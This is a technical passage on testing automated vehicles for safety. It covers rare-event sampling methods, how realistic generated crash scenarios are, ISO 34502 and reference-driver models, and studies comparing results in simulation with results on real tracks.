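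A crash could occur where the formula marks no moment as critical. The other cars then behave as in normal traffic, so the crash is as rare in testing as on the road, and its weight is close to 1 instead of the average of about 1/20,000. The evaluator would almost certainly see no such crash in 91,000 biased runs, but if one did occur, it would raise the estimate to about 70 times the true rate.

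### Samplers built on Markov chains and flows

More recent methods try to cover several failure types from the start. Delecki and colleagues' sampler chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation. One model of an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has six disturbances at each of 200 steps, so the sampler has to learn a rule for choosing six numbers at a time instead of a distribution over all 1,200.

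To train the rule, the program keeps a set of runs and repeatedly proposes a replacement for each, drawn from the current sampler. It always accepts a replacement with a larger weight, and accepts one with a smaller weight w′ with probability w′/w, where w is the existing run's weight. These weights also include a factor that rises smoothly from zero to one around the failure threshold, so near-accidents count too. The accepted runs form a Markov chain that gradually approaches the distribution of real failures, and the program refits the sampler to them after each round.

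The table shows the average error and spread over ten trials of 50,000 runs.

| System | Failures per million runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Delecki and colleagues' sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | −39 ± 99% | −54 ± 5% | −4 ± 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 59 | +15 ± 36% | −22 ± 11% | −2 ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 22 | +30 ± 55% | −18 ± 50% | −5 ± 27% |
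| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 66 | +39 ± 88% | +63 ± 175% | +6 ± 10% |

The new sampler found both of the pendulum's failure types because pushing the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans can cause either one. A failure type that needs an unrelated disturbance in the same state would be harder to cover, since the sampler uses a single normal distribution in each state. The reference rates come from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, these include only about 200 failures, so its reference rate has a standard error of about 7 percent, and an error of 4 percent can't be distinguished from zero.

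A mixture of distributions can cover several failure types, but its components may all settle on the same one. In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) pass several normal distributions through one shared normalising flow and add a training term that favours differences between the components. During training, they also draw some scenarios from a broad "defensive" distribution to look for failures outside the current mixture. The method doesn't need any known failures to start with.

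Helal and Elvira calculate each scenario's weight by dividing by the density of the whole mixture instead of the component that produced the scenario. A scenario from the edge of one component then doesn't get a huge weight if another component covers it well. They report accurate estimates with fewer runs on a range of engineering reliability problems. However, their final estimate uses only samples from the learned mixture, so it leaves out any failure type that training missed.

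All these methods also need an accurate operational distribution p, since a wrong p makes every weight wrong. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, use flows to estimate p by modelling how often each combination of scenario parameters occurs in recorded traffic. They report that flows can estimate the uncertainty in the calculated risk better than an older method of fitting distributions.

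### Upper limits that hold for an imperfect sampler

An evaluator can get a guarantee against missed failure types by making sure that the sampler never draws any scenario too seldom. Suppose q(x) is at least p(x)/M for every scenario x, for some known number M. A failure type with probability m in real use then comes up in each test with probability at least m/M. The chance that n tests all miss it is at most

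(1 − m/M)ⁿ,

which is below 5 percent once m exceeds about 3M/n. No weight can be larger than M either, so standard inequalities for bounded quantities give an upper limit on the whole failure probability, however badly the evaluator chose the rest of the sampler.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to draw a fixed share of the tests from p itself. With a share of 10 percent, M is 10. In the gust example, 500 such tests can only limit the probability of a missed failure type to 6 percent, while the failures above 4.5 have a probability of 3.4 in a million. By the 3/p rule, ruling out a missed type as common as those would take about 8.8 million tests, including 880,000 plain ones drawn from p. The biased tests make the estimate for known failure types more precise, but the guarantee against unknown types requires as many plain tests as it would without importance sampling. The upper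 limit of Dietrich and colleagues also relies on plain tests.

Getting the same guarantee from fewer tests requires a smaller M. Since p and q both add up to 1, q can't exceed p everywhere, so M can fall below 1 only if the evaluator leaves out scenarios already known to be safe. Suppose someone has proved that the system never fails in gusts between −3 and 3, which make up 99.73 percent of all gusts. The evaluator can then draw every test from p restricted to the remaining 0.27 percent, which makes M 0.0027. About 2,400 tests without a failure would then limit the total failure probability to 3.4 in a million.

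The estimate in this case depends mostly on the proof that the system can't fail in an ordinary gust. If that proof is wrong, none of the 2,400 tests could reveal the error. For a car that relies on cameras, the equivalent would be a proof that it never fails in ordinary traffic, which current verification methods can't provide.

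## Completeness and realism in generated scenarios

Importance weights can correct for testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real traffic, but an evaluator first needs scenarios to test. A complete set contains every kind of situation that matters for safety, and a realistic one matches real traffic in behaviour and in frequency. These aims conflict because a complete set must include dangerous situations that are missing from evaluators' records, and evaluators know least about what is realistic in those situations.

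Recorded traffic is the obvious source of realistic scenarios because it shows how people actually drive, but it contains only events that have already happened. Peng and colleagues start from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 urban scenes of 20 seconds each. That is less than six hours of driving, with very few dangerous moments.

Replay also becomes unrealistic as soon as the system under test drives differently from the car that made the recording. If the system brakes earlier, the recorded car behind keeps its recorded speed and runs into it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators typically replay recordings or move other vehicles by simple rules. Such rules reproduce overall traffic patterns but not the variety of individual drivers.

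An adversarial search with no limits on how other vehicles behave could in principle find every possible collision. Many of these collisions would involve behaviour no real driver shows, such as a car that crosses three lanes and corrects its course each time the system swerves away.

### Three kinds of realism

A generated scenario can be unrealistic in three ways:

- It is physically impossible, as when a car brakes at 20 m/s² or turns on the spot.
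- Its movements are possible, but no driver would make them in that situation, such as accelerating towards a stationary car in plain view.
- Its events do happen, but the test set contains them more often or less often than traffic does.

Physical possibility is the easiest requirement to enforce. Most generators produce accelerations and steering, limit both, and calculate the positions with a model of how vehicles move. But a model that is too simple also excludes real scenarios. For example, a model without friction can't produce a skid. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* that vehicle models with friction would make it possible to include slipping.

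Plausible behaviour is harder to define because it depends on what the driver can see and what everyone else is doing. Plausibility is also hard to separate from frequency. People do fall asleep at the wheel, drive drunk and go the wrong way up slip roads, so a filter that removes all odd behaviour will remove these real cases too.

### Can weighting restore realism?

As a rough rule, evaluators can give up realistic frequency but nothing else, since weighting restores realistic frequency afterwards, though the full reasons are more complicated.

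The weight of a scenario is p/q, its probability in traffic divided by its probability in testing. An impossible scenario has a p of zero, so its weight is zero and it wastes a run without biasing the estimate. Weighting can therefore correct for impossible and implausible scenarios if the evaluator knows p, but nobody knows p for strange behaviour. Suppose a system always crashes when another driver chases it, which really happens in one encounter in 10 million, and otherwise crashes in one encounter in a million. The true crash rate is 1.1 in a million. If the evaluator's traffic model gives the chase a probability of one in 10,000, the weighted estimate is 101 in a million, about 90 times too high.

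Weighting also changes only how much a result counts, not the result itself. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a run may end in a pass where the real car would have crashed, and no weight will turn that pass into a failure. The same problem arises if the weights cover only the starting positions and a driver model generates everything that follows. If the simulated drivers never slow down for a merging car, the simulation will produce crashes that real drivers would have prevented, however the evaluator weights the starting positions.

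Even frequency can be recovered only if the evaluator knows q, the probability of generating each scenario, and the generator can produce every scenario that matters. If a scenario is never tested, there is no result to weight. Many recent generators adjust a scenario repeatedly or keep the best of several candidates, which makes q very hard to calculate. The evaluator can then weight only by category. If lane changes cause 60 percent of the generated crashes but 20 percent of real ones, each generated lane-change crash counts as a third of a crash. This corrects the mix of crash types, but the generated lane changes may still be too abrupt.

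### How generators set the balance

Most recent generators learn from recordings of ordinary traffic and then push the result towards danger. How hard they push determines the balance.

A penalty for unlikely behaviour is the simplest control. Suppose a program looks for the scenario with the lowest value of

miss distance − λ × log p.

In the left-turn example used for search algorithms, a run of ten undisturbed steps avoids a collision by 3 metres and scores 3 + 0.24λ. The crash caused by one hard acceleration scores 7.1λ. The program returns the crash if λ is below about 0.44 and ordinary traffic if λ is higher. No value of λ is correct in itself, so the designer decides how unlikely an event can be and still be worth finding.

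Diffusion and flow-matching models are generative models that turn random numbers, step by step, into movements that resemble recorded traffic. A guided sampler also calculates and applies a small change at some or all of these steps to make the scenario more dangerous. Peng and colleagues guide their model with a weighted sum of five terms. One term rewards a collision, and another penalises unintended collisions and driving off the road. The weights and an overall guidance scale set the balance.

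Training data can also determine how dangerous the generated scenarios are. Gong and colleagues took about 500 near-misses from real driving logs, such as abrupt cut-ins and hard braking. They added about 10,000 simulated ones, in which a chosen car cut in or braked hard according to simple rules. One part of their model compresses each scenario into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation. A second part, called the flow, learns to shift the numbers for an ordinary scene into the range typical of near-misses, and a decoder turns the shifted numbers back into traffic. Stopping the flow partway gives a milder scenario.

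A fifth of the real near-misses, about 100, were set aside, and the model continued each one from its opening moments. The table shows how the result depends on the mix of near-misses used to train the flow.

| Share of real near-misses in training | Generated near-misses | Average distance from the real movements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.5% | 7.98 m |
| 20% | 45.8% | 7.49 m |
| 40% | 58.3% | 7.19 m |
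| 60% | 58.3% | 7.31 m |
| 100% | 35.4% | 8.28 m |

The mixtures of real and simulated near-misses did better than either source alone on both realism and danger. The real near-misses were too few to learn from, and the simulated ones were too crude. With about 100 test scenarios, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

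In the main comparison, the new model produced near-misses in 45.8 percent of cases. Without the flow, it did so in 22.9 percent. STRIVE, an older generator that searches a learned traffic model for collisions, produced them in 30.2 percent. None of the real near-misses contained a collision, but 7 percent of vehicles collided in STRIVE's scenarios and 1.6 percent in the new model's.

"Near-miss" is used loosely here to mean that the time to collision (TTC) with the vehicle ahead fell below 3 seconds, twice the usual limit of 1.5. A car 29 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s would qualify, even though its driver would need to brake at only 1.7 m/s² to avoid a collision. The measure also excludes vehicles that approach from the side.

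### Forcing a collision

Guidance makes a collision more likely without ensuring one. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a hard constraint. Each time it re-plans, the program picks a vehicle to act as the adversary and one of four collision types (rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on), based on distance, the angle between the cars and the lanes they occupy. The flow-matching model then generates the adversary's accelerations and turns in 20 steps. After each of these steps, the program makes roughly the smallest change that would put the two cars in contact half a second to a second later, at the right angle and with enough closing speed (at least 7 m/s for a head-on collision).

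The system under test can still brake or swerve, so the collision may not happen. The table compares the method with STRIVE and two guided diffusion models, CCDiff and SAFE-SIM, in eight-second simulations based on nuScenes.

| Generator | Runs with a collision | Realism distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CCDiff | 4.0% | 0.49 |
| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.63 |
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 0.83 |
| CCFM | 46.4% | 0.78 |

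CCDiff produced the most realistic traffic and the fewest collisions, as one would expect if making traffic realistic conflicts with causing collisions. But CCFM beat STRIVE on both measures, so a better method can sometimes improve one without worsening the other.

When Li and colleagues added the constraint to their own unguided model, collisions rose from 8.2 to 46.4 percent of runs, while the realism distance rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. Ordinary guidance had raised collisions only to 10.2 percent, with a distance of 0.92. Forcing a crash therefore seems to reduce realism very little, but this conclusion depends on what the distance measures.

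### What realism scores fail to detect

The realism distance is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in values needed to turn one histogram into another. Li and colleagues calculate it for forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), then average the three. According to the supplement to their paper, the histograms cover only the vehicles that react to traffic. This excludes the adversary, the one car that the constraint forces into a collision, so its behaviour could affect the score only through other vehicles' reactions.

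In the study's runs that ended in a collision, the adversary had left the road in 10 percent of cases, and at impact it was on average 24.9 metres from where the recorded car had been. Neither figure shows whether a person might have driven that way, because any new manoeuvre has to leave the recorded path.

Adding the adversary to the histograms would hardly help, because the score averages the one second that matters with all the others. Suppose a scene has 20 cars and lasts eight seconds, and in the last second one driver accelerates at 3 m/s² towards a crash instead of braking at 3 m/s². This changes one of 160 values by 6 m/s², which shifts the acceleration distance by at most 0.04 m/s².

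Histograms also don't record the situation in which each value occurs. Swapping real drivers' complete acceleration and jerk records between cars would leave all three histograms unchanged and the distance at zero, yet cars would brake on empty roads and speed up into queues.

Gong and colleagues also compare histograms using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For acceleration, their unmodified model scored 0.101 and their near-miss model 0.131. Lower scores mean a closer match, so the unmodified model looked closer to real near-misses even though it produced half as many near-misses as the other model. This is probably because most vehicles in a near-miss scene drive normally, so a generator can score well by producing normal driving. Their other measure, distance from the real movements, penalises a plausible cut-in from the left if the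 recorded one came from the right.

A better test is to examine the seconds before impact. Peng and colleagues divide a crash into four stages and compare how long each lasts. In STRIVE and another older generator, the adversary mostly kept accelerating into the conflict and showed little emergency response. Histograms of all vehicles could easily hide this behavior.

Their own generator, CrashSim, takes the sequence of events from real crashes. A vision-language model is given an ordinary scene and identifies a vehicle that might cause a crash and how it might do so. The program then searches a library of reconstructed crashes and near-crashes for a similar event. It transfers that event's relative motion and the timing of its stages to the new scene to guide a diffusion model. If nothing in the library is similar enough, the program gives the diffusion model no crash pattern.

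In the generated crashes, the emergency response took up 22 percent of the sequence, compared with 32 percent in real crashes and 12 percent in crashes generated without the library. This comparison isn't fully independent, because the guidance rewards the program for matching the same stages. But it shows that even a generator designed to include the human emergency response produces too little of it.

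Peng and colleagues also compared the share of each crash type with real statistics. The total variation distance was 0.093, which means 9.3 percent of the crashes would have to change category to match the real mix. Without the vision-language model, the figure was 28.1 percent. The model's instructions include real crash statistics, which partly explains the closer match. Lane-change crashes are still too common because the nuScenes scenes contain many cars in adjacent lanes.

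A correct mix of crash types does not measure how often any of them happens per mile. The mix and the library also come from human drivers' crashes, so they have the same limitation as tests built from crash reports.

With this method, Peng and colleagues built nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five driving planners on it. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst planner was 0.08 in the ordinary scenes and 0.58 in nuCrash, so the scenarios separate planners that score similarly in ordinary traffic. However, the program built each scenario around the recorded path of the car that the planner later replaces. A planner that drives a little slower than the recorded car may avoid a crash simply because it hasn't reached the intended collision point when the other vehicle gets there.

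### Foreseeable and preventable events

An evaluator can't use realism scores to determine which scenarios a system ought to handle. Li and colleagues found a collision rate of 51.6 percent for a planner that follows simple car-following rules and 36.1 percent for one with explicit collision avoidance. Some of the crashes were therefore avoidable, but the study doesn't separate these from crashes that no planner could have prevented.

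ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022 on scenario-based testing for motorways and similar roads, offers a way to draw this line. Its aim is that an automated system should cause no accident that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. (A newer ISO standard, described in Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, deals with a different question, whether the results of virtual tests are trustworthy.)

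"Foreseeable" limits the set of scenarios. Engineers list the ways in which traffic, perception and vehicle control can go wrong, then use traffic data to set a range for each parameter. For cut-ins, they might choose ranges that include 99.9 percent of the recorded gaps and speeds. Within that set, a crash is "preventable", and counts as a failure of the system, if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it.

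This makes completeness achievable, because the set of scenarios no longer has to include everything that could happen. It also gives realism a practical meaning. Engineers can exclude a car that swerves across at the last moment because nobody could have avoided the crash, without deciding whether any driver would swerve like that.

### Reference drivers

To decide what counts as preventable, evaluators need a reference driver, a model of how a competent and careful person would respond. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains a simple one. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking of about 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds.

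Suppose another car cuts in with a closing speed of 6 m/s and then keeps its speed, and the reference driver's reaction time is measured from the cut-in. The gap shrinks by 6.9 metres before the driver brakes, by 3.1 metres while the braking builds up, and by 0.9 metres at full braking. The driver needs a gap of about 11 metres to avoid a crash, so crashes at shorter gaps count as unpreventable. The made-up controller needs only 5.25 metres, but a much worse system that crashed at every gap below 10 metres would also meet the standard at this closing speed. The choice of reference driver therefore determines how good a system has to be.

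Such a driver only reacts, whereas a careful person may notice a car drifting towards the lane marking and slow down before it crosses. If this reduces the closing speed by 2 m/s, a driver with the same reactions needs a gap of only 6.7 metres to avoid a crash. Crashes at gaps between 6.7 and 11 metres then become preventable, and the system that crashed below 10 metres no longer meets the standard.

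In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a model of this more anticipatory kind, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). ReD is meant to represent a careful, competent human driver, and Waymo uses it to assess how well its own system avoids crashes. According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the company's earlier models reproduced only "last-second, reactive" manoeuvres, while ReD also reproduces behaviour leading up to a crash.

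ReD uses active inference, a neuroscience theory that people constantly predict what will happen and act to keep surprise low. If a car ahead behaves unexpectedly, the modelled driver's surprise rises and prompts a response. According to *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026), the modelled driver also has human limits, such as judging an approaching vehicle by how quickly it grows in view and needing 0.2 seconds to move a foot between pedals.

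A company that builds its own benchmark has an interest in how demanding it is. A weak reference driver would make crashes that a good human would avoid look unavoidable, and an unrealistically quick one would make crashes that no person could have prevented look preventable. *Nature Communications* published the research, and *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the paper, discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the company partly funded the work in Delft. Dent reports that Waymo offers an academic licence, so outside researchers may be able to check how demanding the driver is.

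### Events that nobody foresaw

The main objection to the standard is that it leaves out the events people least expect. This can happen even in a familiar scenario. In the running example, one cut-in in 10,000 has a gap so short that the made-up controller crashes. A range that leaves out the shortest 0.1 percent of gaps would exclude all of those crashes, so the controller would pass with no failures.

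A list of scenarios can also omit whole types of event. If it is based on human driving, it may leave out something people do without thinking, such as recognising the pedestrian with a bicycle in the Tempe collision.

One reply is that a pass mark needs a limit on which scenarios count, because otherwise a regulator could fail any system by inventing an unavoidable crash. On this view, the standard sets what a manufacturer must demonstrate, and testers remain free to search far beyond it. That is reasonable, but a developer with a limited budget may well stop at what the standard requires.

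Defenders can also point out that preventability doesn't depend on foresight. An evaluator can run the reference driver on any crash, including one just found by a search or on a real road. If the driver would have avoided the crash, the evaluator adds it to the list, and it is foreseeable from then on. The list improves this way, though the first example may be a real accident.

A third reply is that many surprising events consist of familiar parts. Engineers do not need to imagine a sofa falling off a lorry if the tests already include obstacles that appear suddenly at various distances. This works well for braking and steering, because the required braking depends on distance and closing speed, whatever the object is. It works less well for perception, since a detector that recognises boxes and tyres may not recognise a sofa.

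## What simulators leave out

Simulator fidelity is how closely a system's results in simulation agree with its results in the world. It is never perfect, because the people who build a simulator can't model everything. A test with a simulated sofa, for example, shows whether a car would brake for a real one only if both sofas affect the car's detector in the same way. Simulated rain, brakes and other drivers also have to affect the car as real ones would.

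### Hidden failures and false ones

Like the simulator errors in the ACAS X searches, a simplification can hide a real failure or produce a false one that the system would avoid on the road.

| Layer | Example of a simplification | Real failure it hides | False failure it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera images without noise, and lidar (laser range measurements) with too few points | Noise makes the detector lose a cyclist | The detector misses a pedestrian whom a denser lidar scan would show |
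| Vehicle physics | The same grip on every road | The car slides on a wet road | The car crashes on a road with better grip than the simulator assumes |
| Other road users | Recorded cars that never react | A driver overtakes because the system hesitates | The car behind runs into the system when it brakes early |
| Objects and events | No floodwater and no brake lights | The car drives into a flooded underpass | A system that relies on brake lights reacts too late |

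The made-up cut-in controller shows how much the physics can matter. When it closes at 6 m/s on a car that keeps its speed, it needs a gap of 5.25 metres if it can brake at 8 m/s², but 6.6 metres on a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s². For gaps between these two, a simulator that assumes dry roads everywhere misses the crashes that would happen on wet roads, and one that assumes wet roads everywhere reports false crashes on dry ones. Leaving out a 0.2-second brake delay has almost the same effect as ignoring the rain, because the gap shrinks by 1.2 metres during the delay.

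Making every assumption pessimistic doesn't always make a test more cautious, because an assumption that makes one part of a scenario harder can make another part easier. If every car in the simulator has poor grip, the car in front can't brake hard either, which makes the cut-in less dangerous.

### From simulated passes to real safety

A developer who offers simulated results as evidence of safety relies on three premises:

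- The system passes in simulated scenarios that represent its ODD.
- The system in the simulator is the same as the one on the road, including its timing.
- If the system passes a scenario in simulation, it would also pass it in the world.

If all three premises are true, the system is safe in the scenarios that the simulated ones represent. The first premise depends on how the evaluator chose the tests. The second can be false because the same software can behave differently on a faster or slower computer.

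The third premise concerns only passes, because false failures waste time but don't make an unsafe system look safe. It is also stronger than an evaluator needs for estimating a failure rate, since the estimate won't be too low as long as hidden failures are no more common than false ones.

Finding faults requires much less simulator fidelity than supporting a safety claim. Testers can repeat each simulated failure on a test track and discard the false ones. They can't repeat millions of simulated passes, so a safety claim depends on passes that mostly go unchecked.

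### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same tests in a simulator and on a track in California. A Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, turned right while a pedestrian crossed the road, pausing partway. The tests varied in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing, and how long they waited.

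The simulator contained a detailed copy of the track, built from lidar scans and photographs. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which put the pedestrian about 40 centimetres from the front bumper. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2 percent were unsafe.

Fremont and colleagues ran seven of these tests on the track, where a motorised platform moved a pedestrian dummy. The "marginal" tests in the table were safe in simulation but had parameters close to those of unsafe tests.

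| Result in simulation | Tests | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distance on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 1.9–2.2 m | 8 | 5 | 1.6–6.2 m |
| Marginal | 3 | 4.1–5.9 m | 10 | 1 | 1.9–14.4 m |
| Safe | 2 | 5.5–6.0 m | 5 | 0 | 2.8–9.0 m |

The real result matched the simulated one in 62.5 percent of the runs of unsafe tests and 93.3 percent of the runs of safe and marginal tests. In one run of an unsafe test, the car hit the dummy.

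The simulator matched 19 of the 23 track runs, the most that a simulator giving one verdict per test could have matched. All four mismatches came from tests that were safe in some runs and unsafe in others. The distances in simulation and on the track agreed much less well. In one marginal test, the car passed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation and 1.94 metres from the dummy on the track. In one track run of a supposedly safe test, it came within 2.79 metres of the dummy, only just outside the limit.

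Even if 93.3 percent of simulated passes are correct, the simulator could miss most of the real failures, because simulated passes greatly outnumber simulated failures. If 62.5 percent of the roughly 26 simulated failures were real, the simulator would catch about 16 real failures. If one in 15 of the 1,268 simulated passes was wrong, it would miss about 85 more. The true share of wrong passes is probably lower, since two thirds of the 15 runs were of marginal tests. But even if only 1.3 percent of the passes were wrong, the simulator would miss half of the real failures.

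Some of the disagreement came from the track, where a person watched a countdown and triggered the dummy by hand because the platform couldn't start it automatically at the right moment. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings. At the worst point, the simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The researchers suggest that the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely, which would explain why the simulated car turned more sharply. Other possible causes include sparser lidar data in simulation and differences between the computers that ran Apollo.

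The researchers concluded that the simulator was good at choosing track tests but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. They also examined why the real car failed. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other four its planner kept switching between yielding and going first. They diagnosed only the track failures, so the simulated failures may have had different causes, even when the same test failed on the track.

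Such comparisons are expensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

### A model car and its digital twin

A smaller car allows many more comparisons. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a one-sixteenth-scale model car around an 11-metre indoor track at up to 5 km/h. They built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and track, and matched its camera settings and steering angles to those of the physical car. They used three neural networks, one at a time, to steer.

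All three could complete 50 laps in both settings without leaving the track. Stocco and colleagues then altered the camera images as the car drove. Some alterations imitated fog, blur or a change in brightness, and others were adversarial patterns designed to push the steering to one side. The researchers scored each lap from 0 (no failure) to 15 (leaving the track for good near the start).

| Change to the images | Test conditions | Same score | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real track |
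|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, blur, brightness and similar | 285 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 56% | 44% | 0% |

Matching scores is a strict standard, because two laps that both end off the track can have different scores. A simpler comparison uses 86 conditions in which the simulated car completed its lap without a failure. The real car did the same in 61 of them (71 percent) and failed in the other 25.

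Simulation missed the most failures when brightness and contrast changed. Under these changes, the cars completed 18 of 45 laps without a failure in simulation but 7 of 45 on the real track. Adversarial patterns caused more failures in simulation than on the track. One network failed in 8 of 12 simulated laps and in none of the 12 real ones. Stocco and colleagues think the natural noise in real images disrupted the patterns, which work best on clean, predictable pixels.

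Agreement between simulation and reality also depended on the measure used. In normal driving, the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the car's position on the track differed. The real car steered less smoothly, perhaps because its motor and steering took time to respond and its images were noisier. An evaluator who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

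The comparison has two weaknesses. Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, so some of the differences between the two settings may come from training. The fog was also digital in both settings, so the study doesn't show how the car would cope with real fog.

The simulator was still useful for deciding what to test in the real world. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain each network was by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and comparing the steering angles. If they had repeated only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty on the real track, they would have skipped 44 of the 86 real laps and still found 21 of the 25 failures. They report missing 5 percent of the severe failures, but they calculated this by dividing the four missed failures by all 86 conditions. All four were severe, so they would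 have missed 19 percent of the 21 severe failures.

Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by simulating less. In Feng and colleagues' track tests, a real car drove among virtual ones, so nobody had to simulate its brakes or tyres. The virtual drivers and the images of their cars could still be inaccurate.

### Comparing failure rates

Both studies compared results test by test. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates instead, with a measure they call risk estimation fidelity. Write s for the system's true failure rate in the simulator and r for its true rate on the road. Tests give an estimate of each, ŝ and r̂. The simulator is good enough if

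Pr(|ŝ − r̂| < ε) > 1 − α,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence. The difference between the estimates has three parts:

ŝ − r̂ = (ŝ − s) + (s − r) + (r − r̂).

The first and last parts are sampling errors, which shrink as evaluators run more simulated and road tests. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, a failure is a near-miss, the tolerance is 0.02 and the required confidence is 0.95. Road tests produce 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios, a rate of 0.034. Simulation produces 45 in 2,000, a rate of 0.0225. The variance of each estimate is its rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of tests:

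0.034 × 0.966 / 500 = 0.0000657

0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000 = 0.0000110.

The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, about 0.0088. A normal distribution with this spread, centred on the observed difference of −0.0115, gives a probability of 0.83 for values between −0.02 and 0.02, so the simulator fails the check. Zhao and colleagues then imagine two attempts to fix this, both compared with the same 500 road tests.

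| Attempt | Simulated near-misses | Simulated rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 45 in 2,000 | 0.0225 | 0.83 |
| More simulated tests | 102 in 4,000 | 0.0255 | 0.91 |
| Better simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 0.0290 | just over 0.95 |

Extra simulated tests did little to reduce the uncertainty, most of which comes from having just 500 road tests. The confidence rose to 0.91 mainly because the new runs happened to give a higher rate. If the rate had stayed at 0.0225, doubling the number of simulated tests would have raised the confidence only to 0.84, and even unlimited simulation only to 0.85.

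After approving the simulator, the evaluator runs 50,000 simulated tests and estimates a failure rate between 2.7 and 3.0 percent. This narrow interval describes failures in the simulator, while the road tests alone are compatible with any rate from about 1.8 to 5.0 percent. Because the evaluator used the same 500 road tests to improve the simulator and to approve it, the simulator may partly match chance features of that sample.

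Zhao and colleagues recognise most of these limits. They regard a failed check as good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample is unrepresentative. A pass is much weaker evidence, and an evaluator would have to combine it with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well it was developed. They also note that missed hazards are far worse than false alarms, although the check treats both alike.

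The near-miss rate in simulation can also equal the rate on the road even though the failures differ. If all the near-misses on the road involve cyclists and all those in simulation involve lane changes, a developer who fixes the simulated failures will leave the real ones in place.

### Why rare failures defeat the check

Suppose a system fails in one real scenario in 10,000 and never fails in the simulator. An evaluator who runs 500 road tests has a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures. If that happens, both estimated failure rates are zero, and the formula gives each a variance of zero. The simulator then passes with 100 percent confidence, even though it reproduces none of the real failures. Zhao and colleagues say that their normal approximation doesn't work when failures are this rare, but even a better formula would have no observed failures to work from.

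A tolerance of 0.02 is also useless here because it is 200 times the real failure rate. A meaningful tolerance might be half the rate, or 0.00005. Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated tests, the evaluator would need about 154,000 road tests for the simulated and road estimates to agree that closely with 95 percent confidence. By the 3/p rule, 30,000 road tests with no failures would be enough to show, without a simulator, that the rate is below one in 10,000.

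Evaluators can instead compare more common events, such as near-misses or the distance at which a car first detects a pedestrian. This requires far fewer road tests, but evaluators then have to assume that a simulator accurate for common events is also accurate for rare failures.

### Generated worlds

Developers have begun to simulate rare events they have never recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned to generate interactive 3D scenes by training on a very large collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

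Engineers can control a simulation by changing how the car drives, by rearranging roads, signals and other road users, or by describing a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and a flooded street with floating furniture.

The model can also simulate changes to a recorded drive, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Ordinary reconstructions break down if the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the cameras never recorded parts of the new view. Waymo says its model fills these gaps and stays realistic. Long scenes are harder to keep stable, so Waymo developed a more efficient version for them.

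Fleet data may contain no elephants, so generated scenes that include one can reveal failures that replayed drives can't. A failure in a generated scene is useful even if the scene is imperfect, because engineers can examine it and decide whether it could happen on a real road.

A pass is harder to interpret. Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic", but its announcement gives examples instead of figures on how often its driving system behaves the same way in generated and real scenes. Engineers can make this comparison for events the fleet has recorded, but not for events the fleet has never encountered, where the model is most useful. For instance, the model learned what elephants look like from video, but if no Waymo car has ever scanned one, engineers have no recording to compare with the generated lidar data. Videos of floods also show the water's surface but reveal little about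 how a car's brakes work in it.

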